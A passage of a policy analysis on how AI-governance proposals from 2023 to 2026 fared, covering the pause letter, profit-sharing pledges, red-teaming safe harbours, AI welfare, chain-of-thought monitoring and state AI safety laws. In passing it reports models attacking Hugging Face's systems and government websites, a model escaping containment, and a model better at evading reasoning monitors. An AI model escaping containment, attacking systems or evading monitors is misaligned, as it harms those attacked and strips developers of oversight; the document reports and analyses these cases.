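In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter asked for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

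No major laboratory agreed to the pause, and no government imposed one. In May 2023 Google announced that it was training Gemini, which it intended to rival GPT-4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he said this was already the plan and complained that the letter lacked technical detail. Musk incorporated a new AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter.

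The condition that everyone take part addressed the worry about competitors. The same worry later led METR to include an escape clause. But the condition also made it easy to refuse. Each company could say the others would not stop, and there was no agreed way to check whether a training run exceeded GPT-4, whose size OpenAI had kept secret.

The letter also contained a list of measures for developers and policymakers to work on together, which received far less attention.

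| Other request in the 2023 letter | What followed by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regulators dedicated to AI | The EU opened its AI Office in 2024; the United States has no federal equivalent |
| Tracking of powerful systems and large computing clusters | A US order required reports on both until its revocation in 2025; EU developers must report models above a compute threshold |
| Audits and certification | Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028 |
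| Liability for harm caused by AI | The European Commission abandoned a proposed AI liability law in 2025; new EU product liability rules that cover software start to apply on 9 December 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content | China has required labels since September 2025; the EU's AI Act includes a duty to mark such content |
| Public money for safety research | Britain started the Alignment Project in 2025; the US National Science Foundation had announced its programme a month before the letter |

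All six requests have some counterpart in law or public spending, but several of these measures were under way before March 2023. The EU had been negotiating its AI Act for almost two years, and the Commission had proposed its liability law in September 2022. One documented response from people writing legislation came in April 2023, when a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act published a letter. They found some of the Future of Life Institute's claims alarmist and did not endorse the pause, but they agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention and called for an international summit. Attribution for the six measures is "parallel", meaning that they correspond to the requests but are not known to result from them.

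### When a company did pause

OpenAI has since suspended training twice, without referring to the 2023 letter. In July 2026, its models attacked Hugging Face's systems during a security test. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited that attack and early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. OpenAI had suspended reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

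OpenAI paused again in September after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it suspended training, evaluations and running its most capable models with tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

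These pauses do not count as late adoption of the letter's request, because they lasted weeks, involved one company and followed specific failures. The signatories wanted every developer to stop before anything went wrong. Outsiders also could not verify the reasons for the pauses. Liu reports that some commentators suspected they were marketing, or wondered whether laboratories might start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly.

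Company leaders became more willing to endorse a joint slowdown. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that laboratories might need to slow down as monitoring became less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). Altman told staff about the possibility of a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to a Bloomberg story cited by Siddiqui (2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, OpenAI supported "pacing the frontier" through joint action by laboratories and government intervention, and promised detailed proposals soon.

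A joint pause, unlike a solitary one, could break competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Good intentions are not a dependable defence. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow development had already helped to trigger an antitrust suit. Companies may therefore need a government to authorise or impose the kind of pause that the 2023 letter asked them to arrange among themselves.

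### A promise about future profits

*The Windfall Clause* (2019), presented at a conference in 2020, proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate a significant share of any profits so large that they would be impossible without an economically transformative breakthrough in AI. The money would benefit humanity broadly and, in particular, reduce harm caused by AI. This was the least costly of these requests at the time, because no company had yet earned such profits.

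A simple version shows how remote the obligation would be. Suppose a company promised a fifth of any annual profit above 1 percent of world output. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so the company would owe nothing until its profit passed $1 trillion, which no company has ever earned in a year. If it made $1.5 trillion, and the threshold were exactly $1 trillion, it would owe:

0.2 × ($1.5 trillion − $1 trillion) = $100 billion

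The company would keep the other $1.4 trillion, before tax. Companies are easier to persuade to make such a promise while nobody knows which of them, if any, will make such profits. *Democratising AI* (2023), a paper on ways to share control over AI and its benefits, describes the clause as a middle way for companies that want to show their commitment to the common good. It also notes a concern that taxes might not be enough if a few laboratories captured most of the gains.

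No major AI developer is known to have signed the profit-sharing commitment proposed in *The Windfall Clause*. Cullen O'Keefe and Jade Leung, who co-wrote the paper, later worked on governance at OpenAI, so lack of contact does not explain this. OpenAI already had a similar arrangement, having capped its investors' returns from 2019, at 100 times their money for the earliest, with the rest going to its parent non-profit. The cap predated the paper, so it was not a result of the proposal, and OpenAI abolished it when it restructured in October 2025. The non-profit received a stake of about 26 percent and a right to more shares if the company's value rises enough. It still stands to gain from extreme profits, but investors' returns are no longer capped.

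OpenAI's cap also suggests why a promise to share distant profits may cost a company money today. Investors in a leading AI company pay partly for a small chance of enormous profits, so a promise to give some of those profits away lowers what they will pay now. This mattered much more by 2025, when AI companies needed to raise tens of billions of dollars, than it had in 2020.

### From a statement to a lawsuit

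In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform all humans at practically every intellectual task. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that such systems could be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building them. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and public figures from both the American left and right.

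The statement is a single sentence and does not name anyone to impose the prohibition, though only governments could. The six-month pause requested in the 2023 letter would have ended whether or not anyone had made progress on safety. The statement avoids that weakness by setting conditions for lifting the prohibition, but it gives no way to measure them, so governments could disagree indefinitely about whether scientists agreed. No government appears to have adopted the prohibition.

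On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including the development of superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

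The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts order businesses to stop unlawful or unfair practices. They argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems. Private parties can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that such spending can qualify if an organisation was protecting its existing mission.

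The plaintiffs rely partly on executives' warnings, quoting Amodei and Musk on the chance that AI could destroy civilisation. These statements did not commit the companies to anything, but they may now help persuade a judge. The plaintiffs also cite recent cases in which models escaped test environments and attacked government websites.

State governments have asked courts for orders narrower than a complete halt, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. In October, eight other states sought to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it could ensure they were aligned with human values. OpenAI replied to Florida that rules should apply to the whole industry, "not just one company".

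No court has ruled on the non-profits' claims. Even if they win, any order would bind only the companies they sued, so developers elsewhere could continue.

### Whether cost decides

Cost partly explains which requests were met. Companies gave up little when they stopped selling face recognition to police. Developers refused a pause that would have disrupted their main business, and funders ignored the request to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

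But Amazon would also have given up little by stopping those sales in 2018 and 2019, when it refused. It stopped in June 2020 because protests had made police contracts embarrassing. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 came at a bad time commercially. Liu reports that the company's operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in one quarter, that investors were disappointed with its growth, and that its new monitoring would use about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI may have thought another incident would do it more harm than a pause. Both companies weighed what they would lose by stopping against what they would lose by continuing, and a paper's authors usually have little control over the latter.

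The EU AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ban deprives vendors of two markets and employers of a tool, and legislators adopted it because those losses would not fall on them. Consistent with this, national governments kept emotion recognition legal for the police forces and border agencies they run. The Act justifies the ban partly by the unequal power between employers and workers, or schools and pupils. That reasoning would support a wider ban, since a suspect in a police interview has even less power to refuse, so the narrower ban seems to reflect what governments were unwilling to give up.

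## Papers addressed to AI companies, 2024 to 2026

Between March 2024 and July 2025, researchers published three papers aimed mainly at frontier developers, with requests much less demanding than a pause or a ban. One group asked companies not to punish outsiders who test their models. Another asked them to prepare for the possibility that AI systems have interests of their own, and a third asked them to report how well a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing. The paper on outside testing had 23 authors, none of whom worked for a frontier developer, while more than half of the 41 authors on the written reasoning paper did.

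### A promise not to punish testers

AI companies' terms of service generally forbid users to make a model produce harmful content. The rule is meant to stop criminals, but researchers who test whether a chatbot will help with fraud also have to break it, and they may lose their accounts or be sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Reid Southen, an artist who co-wrote the paper, had reported that Midjourney's image generator plagiarised existing pictures, and Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account.

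Colleagues told the group that such risks led researchers to delay publication or choose less sensitive subjects. Much of the testing also focused on Meta's Llama models, which people can download and attack without an account. This evidence comes from informal conversations and, as the group acknowledges, leaves out anyone the risks deterred completely.

The group asked companies for two commitments:

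- A legal safe harbour: the company will not sue good-faith researchers under US hacking or copyright law, will waive terms of service that forbid their work, and will make their good faith known if someone else sues them.
- A technical safe harbour: the company will make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, will offer access through an independently reviewed programme, and will hear appeals against suspensions.

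In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, respect other users' privacy and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A company's promise could not protect them from prosecution, so the group also wanted governments to clarify when researchers may generate material that is otherwise illegal to produce.

An attacker can claim to be a researcher, so Longpre and colleagues suggested that researchers register their projects in advance with their names, institutions and topics. A company could suspend any unregistered account that broke its rules, and an independent reviewer could hear appeals from registered researchers. Universities or the National AI Research Resource could help decide who qualifies. The scheme would make abuse harder but would work less well for people without an institution, such as Southen.

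### One early success

In late January 2024, after reading a draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre's group considered this the closest to a full legal safe harbour among the seven companies they examined, although its scope was unclear. The extension was a formal commitment, and the draft probably prompted it. The timing and content fit, but the account of OpenAI's reasons comes from Longpre's group.

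According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Cohere's terms also allowed deliberate attacks on its models if the tester disclosed the results, but contained no explicit legal promise. The post announced an open letter, signed by more than 350 researchers and advocates, that made the same two requests.

The letter had little visible effect. In February 2025, six of the paper's co-authors reported in Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. According to a June 2024 memo published by the Federation of American Scientists, few companies had kept their July 2023 promise to the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws.

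Longpre and a larger group followed up in March 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They asked companies to accept reports about every kind of flaw and protect the people who send them. They also asked for a standard reporting form and a shared centre to pass reports on, because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others. The flaw-reporting bill that the House Science Committee approved in June 2026 would have a federal agency do some of this work.

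### What the terms cover in 2026

HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other organisations and does not develop frontier models, came closest to meeting the legal request. In January it launched a safe harbour for AI research that its customers can choose to adopt. The table compares the text of its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* with the bug bounty policy that Anthropic published on HackerOne's site in May 2026.

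| Request from 2024 | HackerOne's template | Anthropic's bug bounty policy |
|---|---|---|
| No lawsuits over safety research | Yes | Only for security research; jailbreaks are out of scope |
| Waiver of conflicting terms of service | Yes, on a limited basis | No |
| Support if someone else sues | Yes, if the researcher asks | No |
| No account suspensions | No explicit promise | No |
| Good faith not left to the company alone | Not covered | Anthropic keeps "final and sole discretion" |

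In 2024, Longpre's group specifically criticized the phrase "final and sole discretion", which Anthropic and Meta both used at the time. Anthropic now adds that it will generally presume good faith if a researcher follows its rules. This offers some reassurance, but Anthropic still makes the final decision.

HackerOne's wording is so close to the paper's that it looks copied, especially the promise to help researchers if a third party sues them. But Longpre's group had drawn on HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research, so HackerOne may have reused its own text. The attribution is therefore classed here as parallel. HackerOne's announcement named no adopters. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but the entry for the AI safe harbour in Anthropic's policy record is blank. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI responded to CyberScoop's questions for its article *HackerOne rolls out industry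 framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's 2024 promise is still in force. On its disclosure page, OpenAI welcomes good-faith hackers but does not mention model safety research, and it refers them to separate bounty rules. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for some safety flaws. It covers, for example, hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent at least half the time, but not jailbreaks, for which OpenAI runs occasional private programmes.

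Both companies therefore want outsiders to look for jailbreaks and have paid people who found them, but mainly through programmes whose participants the companies select. OpenAI also has a network of vetted red-teamers, some of whom may work as little as five to ten hours a year, CyberScoop reports. Such programmes produce useful findings, but the company decides who tests what. The 2024 proposal was meant to protect people the company had not chosen, including its critics. Campaigners have since taken the request to regulators. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* asks for "robust safe harbor provisions for evaluators" in future versions of the European code.

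### The possible interests of AI systems

Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious by about 2035, or will have "robust agency", such as the ability to set goals and reflect on them. Either might make a system a moral patient, something that matters morally for its own sake. They did not claim that any existing system is one. They worried that companies would have to make decisions about a question they had never studied, and could harm systems that matter or harm people by protecting systems that don't.

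"Taking AI Welfare Seriously" (2024) asked companies to acknowledge AI welfare as an issue, assess their systems and prepare policies. Its most specific request was to immediately appoint someone responsible for AI welfare, who would have access to information and could make recommendations on major decisions, but could not set policy alone. The paper deliberately left out more demanding requests, such as a commitment to stop development under certain conditions.

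Long and colleagues recommended adapting a method from animal research for the assessments. Scientists identify behaviour and anatomy that accompany conscious pain in humans, rather than just reflexes, and look for the same markers in another species. In 2021 Jonathan Birch, a co-author of the paper, led a review that applied this method to octopuses, crabs and their relatives, and the British government extended its animal welfare law to them later that year. The method needs changes for AI because language models learn to imitate human writing, so a chatbot's complaint of pain is weak evidence that it feels any. Long and colleagues therefore gave more weight to a system's internal workings.

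Anthropic has acted on all these requests.

| Request | Anthropic's action |
|---|---|
| Appoint a responsible person | Hired Kyle Fish, one of the paper's co-authors, in autumn 2024 |
| Acknowledge the issue | Announced a research programme on model welfare in April 2025 |
| Assess systems, with outside experts | Published a welfare assessment of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, with a contribution from Eleos AI |
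| Prepare policies | Let some models end abusive conversations from August 2025; banned sustained cruelty to its models from 12 November 2026 |

Anthropic announced the ban in October 2026. Business Standard reported that it covers "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" in extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status, so the ban is a precaution of the kind the paper recommended.

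Anthropic's welfare work is regular practice, and its link to the paper is documented because Fish helped write the paper and then worked on the programme. But Fish joined Anthropic before the paper came out. Sam Bowman, a safety research lead at the company, had also argued publicly, in a personal capacity, that it should "lay the groundwork for AI welfare commitments". The paper may have shaped what Anthropic did, but the company was already interested. Its outside assessor, Eleos AI, also had ties to the paper, since Long worked there and Fish had worked on the paper there.

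No other large developer is known to have a programme like Anthropic's. Google advertised for a scientist to study machine consciousness, among other subjects, before the paper appeared. In its published rules, OpenAI instructs its models not to make confident claims about whether they are conscious, which is close to one of the paper's smaller requests. Long and colleagues wanted models to give a rough level of confidence and a reason, and preferred "I am unlikely to be sentient" to a flat denial.

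### Microsoft's objection

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, rejects protecting model welfare, arguing that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. In an August 2025 essay, he warned that systems that only seem conscious would lead people to campaign for AI rights. In December 2026, according to TechSpot, he called protecting model welfare "very dangerous" because models that learn in training that their welfare matters would be very hard to control.

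Long and colleagues had already answered much of this in their 2024 paper. They accepted that people could be fooled into caring for machines that feel nothing, and treated this as one of the two errors that assessments should help to avoid. In their view, a company that is sure its models are not conscious is relying on one contested theory of consciousness. This is a good argument against refusing to study the question, since research could support Suleyman's position as easily as undermine it.

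The paper's answer to the worry about control is weaker. The group told companies to reaffirm their commitment to safety and to look for policies that serve both safety and model welfare, but it acknowledged possible conflicts, such as over reinforcement learning, and left them for later work. However, a company could carry out the assessments and appoint a responsible person without telling its models anything about their welfare. Suleyman's argument about training counts against some ways of acting on the paper, but much less against its main requests.

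### Reporting on written reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Another program can check these steps for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explained in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why this may work best on difficult tasks. Current models can do only limited reasoning internally, so they have to use the text as working memory for long chains of reasoning. A harmful plan that needs a lot of reasoning might therefore leave a readable trace, but this is not guaranteed, and changes in how developers build or train models could make the text less informative.

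The paper asked developers to do three things:

- Develop standard tests of monitorability, meaning how useful the written reasoning is for detecting misbehaviour.
- Publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards once credible tests exist.
- Consider the results when deciding whether to train or release a model.

These cautious requests allow developers to stop publishing test results if the tests prove to have no safety value for them, and to accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a large gain in alignment. Korbak and colleagues warned that a firm promise to preserve written reasoning in its present form might rule out better safety methods. They made no recommendation on whether companies should show the reasoning to users, because public scrutiny could push developers to make it look harmless.

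No company formally endorsed the paper, which represents only the views of the people who wrote it. Eleven of them worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic, and one each at Meta and Amazon. The two lead authors came from the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. Four other people endorsed the paper: Bowman of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton, John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

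Researchers responded most quickly to the request for tests. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) appeared three months later, and Scott Emmons and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind worked on both papers. It proposed using a language model to grade legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains the steps needed to reach the answer). This grading is inexpensive enough to do routinely, but it measures only part of monitorability, since reasoning can be clear and complete and still be hard for a monitor to judge. OpenAI published a broader set of tests in December 2025.

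Some results are now public. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reports that the model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to excerpts published by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Publishing this unflattering result is better evidence of adoption than publishing a good score would have been. But one company's card is not the shared standard the paper called for, which would let readers compare developers.

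No developer is publicly known to have changed its training or withheld a model because the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. A developer could make such a decision privately, so the paper suggested that developers explain in the system card any choice to release a model whose reasoning people cannot monitor.

### What company co-authors change

Employees can speed up adoption because they have access that outsiders lack. Testing how training affects a model's reasoning, for example, requires versions of the model from several stages of training, which only the developer has. Some signers of the 2025 paper were also senior enough to act on it, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

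But employees may also recommend what their companies are already doing. Five of the six OpenAI co-authors had published a paper in March 2025 on monitoring reasoning models and on how training could undermine it. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reported tests of how faithfully the model described its own reasoning, five months before the joint paper recommended similar work. For these two companies, the paper was mostly a joint request for research they had already begun. It may have mattered more to developers that had done no such work, but there is little evidence that they responded.

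Company co-authors may also have made the requests milder. The paper on outside testing, which had no company co-authors, contains draft commitments that a company could copy into its terms. The paper on written reasoning mostly asks developers to "consider" measures. This caution was scientifically justified, because nobody yet knew how to measure monitorability or how much of it was enough. The difference in tone therefore does not prove that employers influenced the text.

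OpenAI's change of terms in January 2024 shows that a company can respond quickly to a paper that none of its employees co-wrote. OpenAI already had a safe harbour for security research and only had to widen it. Ending account bans would have required a new system for deciding who counts as a researcher, and no frontier developer is known to have built one.

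## Expert reports, state laws and the European code, 2024 to 2026

Most frontier developers declined researchers' request for a legal safe harbour, but companies must comply with recommendations that become law. The best-documented case of academic advice becoming law is California's SB 53 of 2025, which followed the veto of a stricter bill.

Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered only the most expensive AI models. It would have required their developers to write safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost regardless of their use, and that it was not based on evidence. The same month, he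 asked three experts for a report on how California should govern AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.

### What California took from its experts

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, is an expert report that takes no position on any particular bill. Its principles follow the motto "trust but verify": companies should disclose more about their models' risks, and outsiders should be able to check what they disclose.

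Wiener already had a smaller bill before the legislature, SB 53, which dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On 8 July 2025, three weeks after the report came out, he expanded it to require safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reports. Newsom signed the final version on 29 September.

According to the legislature's analysis, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", though a later passage refers only to "some" of them. The statute's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), credit the experts and copy several of their principles almost word for word. Bommasani and colleagues called whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing "key instruments to increase transparency". The statute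 copies this sentence but leaves out third-party evaluations.

| Subject | The report's advice | SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks | Companies should disclose risks, safeguards and how the two relate | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | Taken |
| Incident reporting | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users | Developers must report within 15 days; anyone may report | Taken, with a narrow definition of an incident |
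| Whistleblower protection | Consider covering dangers that break no law | Covers such dangers, but only for employees who work on safety risks | Weakened |
| Third-party assessment | Outside evaluations, with legal protection for evaluators | Large developers must describe how they use outsiders, but need not hire any | Mostly left out |
| Thresholds | Make them easy to update; avoid criteria based on a company's size | Main duties apply above $500 million in revenue; only the legislature can change this | Mostly left out |

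SB 53 turned the voluntary practice of publishing a framework into a legal duty, and the state can now seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the law sets no standard for what the framework must achieve. A developer may also change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law would therefore not prevent a rewrite like Anthropic's of February 2026.

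The definition of an incident narrowed over the summer. In the July version, theft of a model's weights counted on its own, but in the final law it counts only if it results in death or injury. A developer may therefore not have to report the theft of even its most dangerous model. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring still counts without any injury if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Bommasani and colleagues wanted incident reports to build evidence about AI's harms, but a system that leaves out most near misses will collect much less of it.

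The legislature did roughly the opposite of what the report advised on thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues warned that a test based on a developer's size could miss small companies with powerful models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations quoted this warning when they asked for changes to the bill. Anthropic quoted "trust but verify" in its letter of support, although the legislature had just removed the bill's main verification provision. The industry groups and Anthropic both used the report to support positions they already held, which Weiss would call symbolic use.

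It is harder to say how much the report changed the law. SB 1047 had already included safety protocols, whistleblower protections and the computing cluster. Companies were also publishing frameworks voluntarily, and Senator Scott Wiener described SB 53 in a press release as codifying their voluntary commitments. The report probably mattered most by improving the bill's chances of becoming law. It gave Wiener a list of measures backed by the governor's own experts, and Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a bill based on advice he had requested. In the signing announcement from the Governor of California (2025), Wiener thanked Newsom for convening the group and helping to refine the bill.

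### Third-party audits in four bills

A third-party audit would let an outsider check whether a developer follows its published framework. Legislators in three states tried four times to require annual audits by law, and three of those attempts failed.

| Bill | Audit clause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Annual audits from 2026 | Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Annual audits from 2030 | Legislators removed the clause in September 2025 |
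| RAISE Act, New York | Annual audits in an early version | Negotiators removed the clause; the governor signed the law in December 2025 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Annual audits from 2028 | The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026 |

According to the committee's July 2025 analysis of *SB 53*, the committee added an audit clause to implement the expert report's recommendations on third-party assessment, and delayed the audits until 2030 so that the new AI auditing industry could grow. About seven weeks later, to meet opponents' concerns, legislators removed the clause and the attorney general's power to update the definition of a large developer, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also took contractors out of the whistleblower protections, so the law does not protect an outside auditor or red-teamer who reports a danger.

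New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. Bommasani and colleagues had noted in June 2025 that New York and Illinois were considering bills with annual audits. The New York legislature's version also allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law has no audits and caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days.

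Illinois state senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the AI text on 11 May 2026 as an amendment to a bill that had been in the Senate since January 2025, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Senate passed it 52–5 ten days later, and the House passed it 110–0 on 27 May. Most of the law follows California's, including its revenue threshold and its definition of catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify the audits as the main difference. A developer that skips its audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation.

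### Who wanted the Illinois audits

Schweikert (2026) reported in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Secure AI, a non-profit that had also sponsored SB 53 in California, testified for the bill. TechNet, a technology industry association, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Jeremy Kudon, who runs a coalition of AI start-ups, called the audits an expensive burden on companies with few or no lawyers.

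Kudon's objection is weak for now because the audits apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A smaller company that adapts a large model might count as a frontier developer and have to publish some information, but it would not need an auditor. The complaint about standards is more serious. John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, said he saw nothing in the first version to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor.

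Edly-Allen responded with amendments that drew on requests from Anthropic, Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments specified who could carry out an audit, what it should cover and how to protect confidential information, and postponed the audits from 2027 to 2028. Curran later became one of the bill's chief co-sponsors. In the House, the sponsor Daniel Didech asked legal staff and a working group of legislators whether anyone could do the audits. They pointed to small specialist firms and the large accounting companies, and he was "comfortable keeping it in the bill" (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Accountability Bill*).

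These reports identify who asked for changes, but not who wrote the first draft of the clause. Much of its wording comes from SB 1047. Both texts require the auditor to recommend improvements to the developer's "policies and processes" and assess its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", and both require the lead auditor to sign the results. A match this close is unlikely to be a coincidence. Illinois also had its own precedents. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, apparently the bill that the California experts mentioned in June 2025, required an annual audit of whether a developer had followed its own protocol. A later bill by Didech, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, did the same. Its findings repeat SB 53's, including the shortened sentence about transparency. They therefore favor whistleblowers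 and information sharing but omit third-party evaluations, even though the bill requires annual audits six sections later.

### What a thorough audit would involve

Four months before Edly-Allen filed her amendment, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) described in *Frontier AI Auditing* the kind of audit they thought AI companies needed. Miles Brundage had also led the 2020 report that recommended a task force on auditing. The new paper argues that public disclosure can never be enough, because many important details have to stay confidential and take expertise to interpret. Financial auditors deal with the same problem by examining private records and publishing a conclusion outsiders can rely on.

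Audits differ in how much they prove, so the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses particular systems | The best existing practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
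| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The paper makes eight recommendations. Policymakers should create a body to oversee AI auditors, like the US body that oversees accountants who audit public companies, and should require audits of AI systems that governments buy. Governments should also clarify for insurers which AI risks their policies may exclude. AI evaluators should set up an accreditation scheme, and good-faith auditors should have legal protection. Companies, philanthropists and others should fund independent checks on audit quality and research into the two highest levels, which leading developers should then try out. The paper does not call for a law making audits compulsory for every large developer, like the one in Illinois.

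| | *Frontier AI Auditing* | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Are the company's safety claims true, and do its practices meet relevant standards? | Has the company substantially complied with the law, including its own framework? |
| Access | Model internals, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff | All materials "reasonably necessary"; the company may forbid copying and require review on its premises |
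| Independence | Disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who change sides, and research into other ways to pay auditors | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other; the company chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result |
| Timing | Regular audits, extra reviews after major changes, and automated monitoring | Once a year |
| Auditors' qualifications | Accreditation and an oversight body | "Demonstrated competence", including access to experts in frontier model safety |
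| Results | Public summary; full report for the board and sometimes regulators | Public summary and redacted report; the state receives a redacted copy |

If a company's framework promises to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons, the auditor required by Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* checks that the company ran the test and published a summary. The kind of auditor Brundage's group had in mind would also ask whether the test was good enough to find the danger, and whether the company had left out results it didn't like. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass the Illinois audit easily. But a company that publishes an impressive framework and ignores it would now have to explain each material deviation in a partly public report.

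The quality of the auditors is a bigger weakness. The CPA Practice Advisor article *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* points out that the law provides no licence, registry or disciplinary board for auditors, and so requires "a profession that does not exist". The paper had asked for accreditation and an oversight body to fill this gap, but Illinois adopted neither. California's legislators had wanted to give the profession until 2030 to develop.

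*Frontier AI Auditing* probably had little influence on the clause. The wording dates from 2024, Illinois had considered compulsory audits well before the paper appeared, and the law lacks the paper's distinctive ideas, such as assurance levels. The attribution is therefore parallel. The paper may have reassured legislators that audits were practical, since its 48 authors came from many of the organisations that a legislator's staff might consult, but Didech did not mention it when he explained his decision. Existing laws also offered precedents. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the clause to audit requirements in the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and in a South Carolina law on the design of services for children.

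### Academics as drafters of the European code

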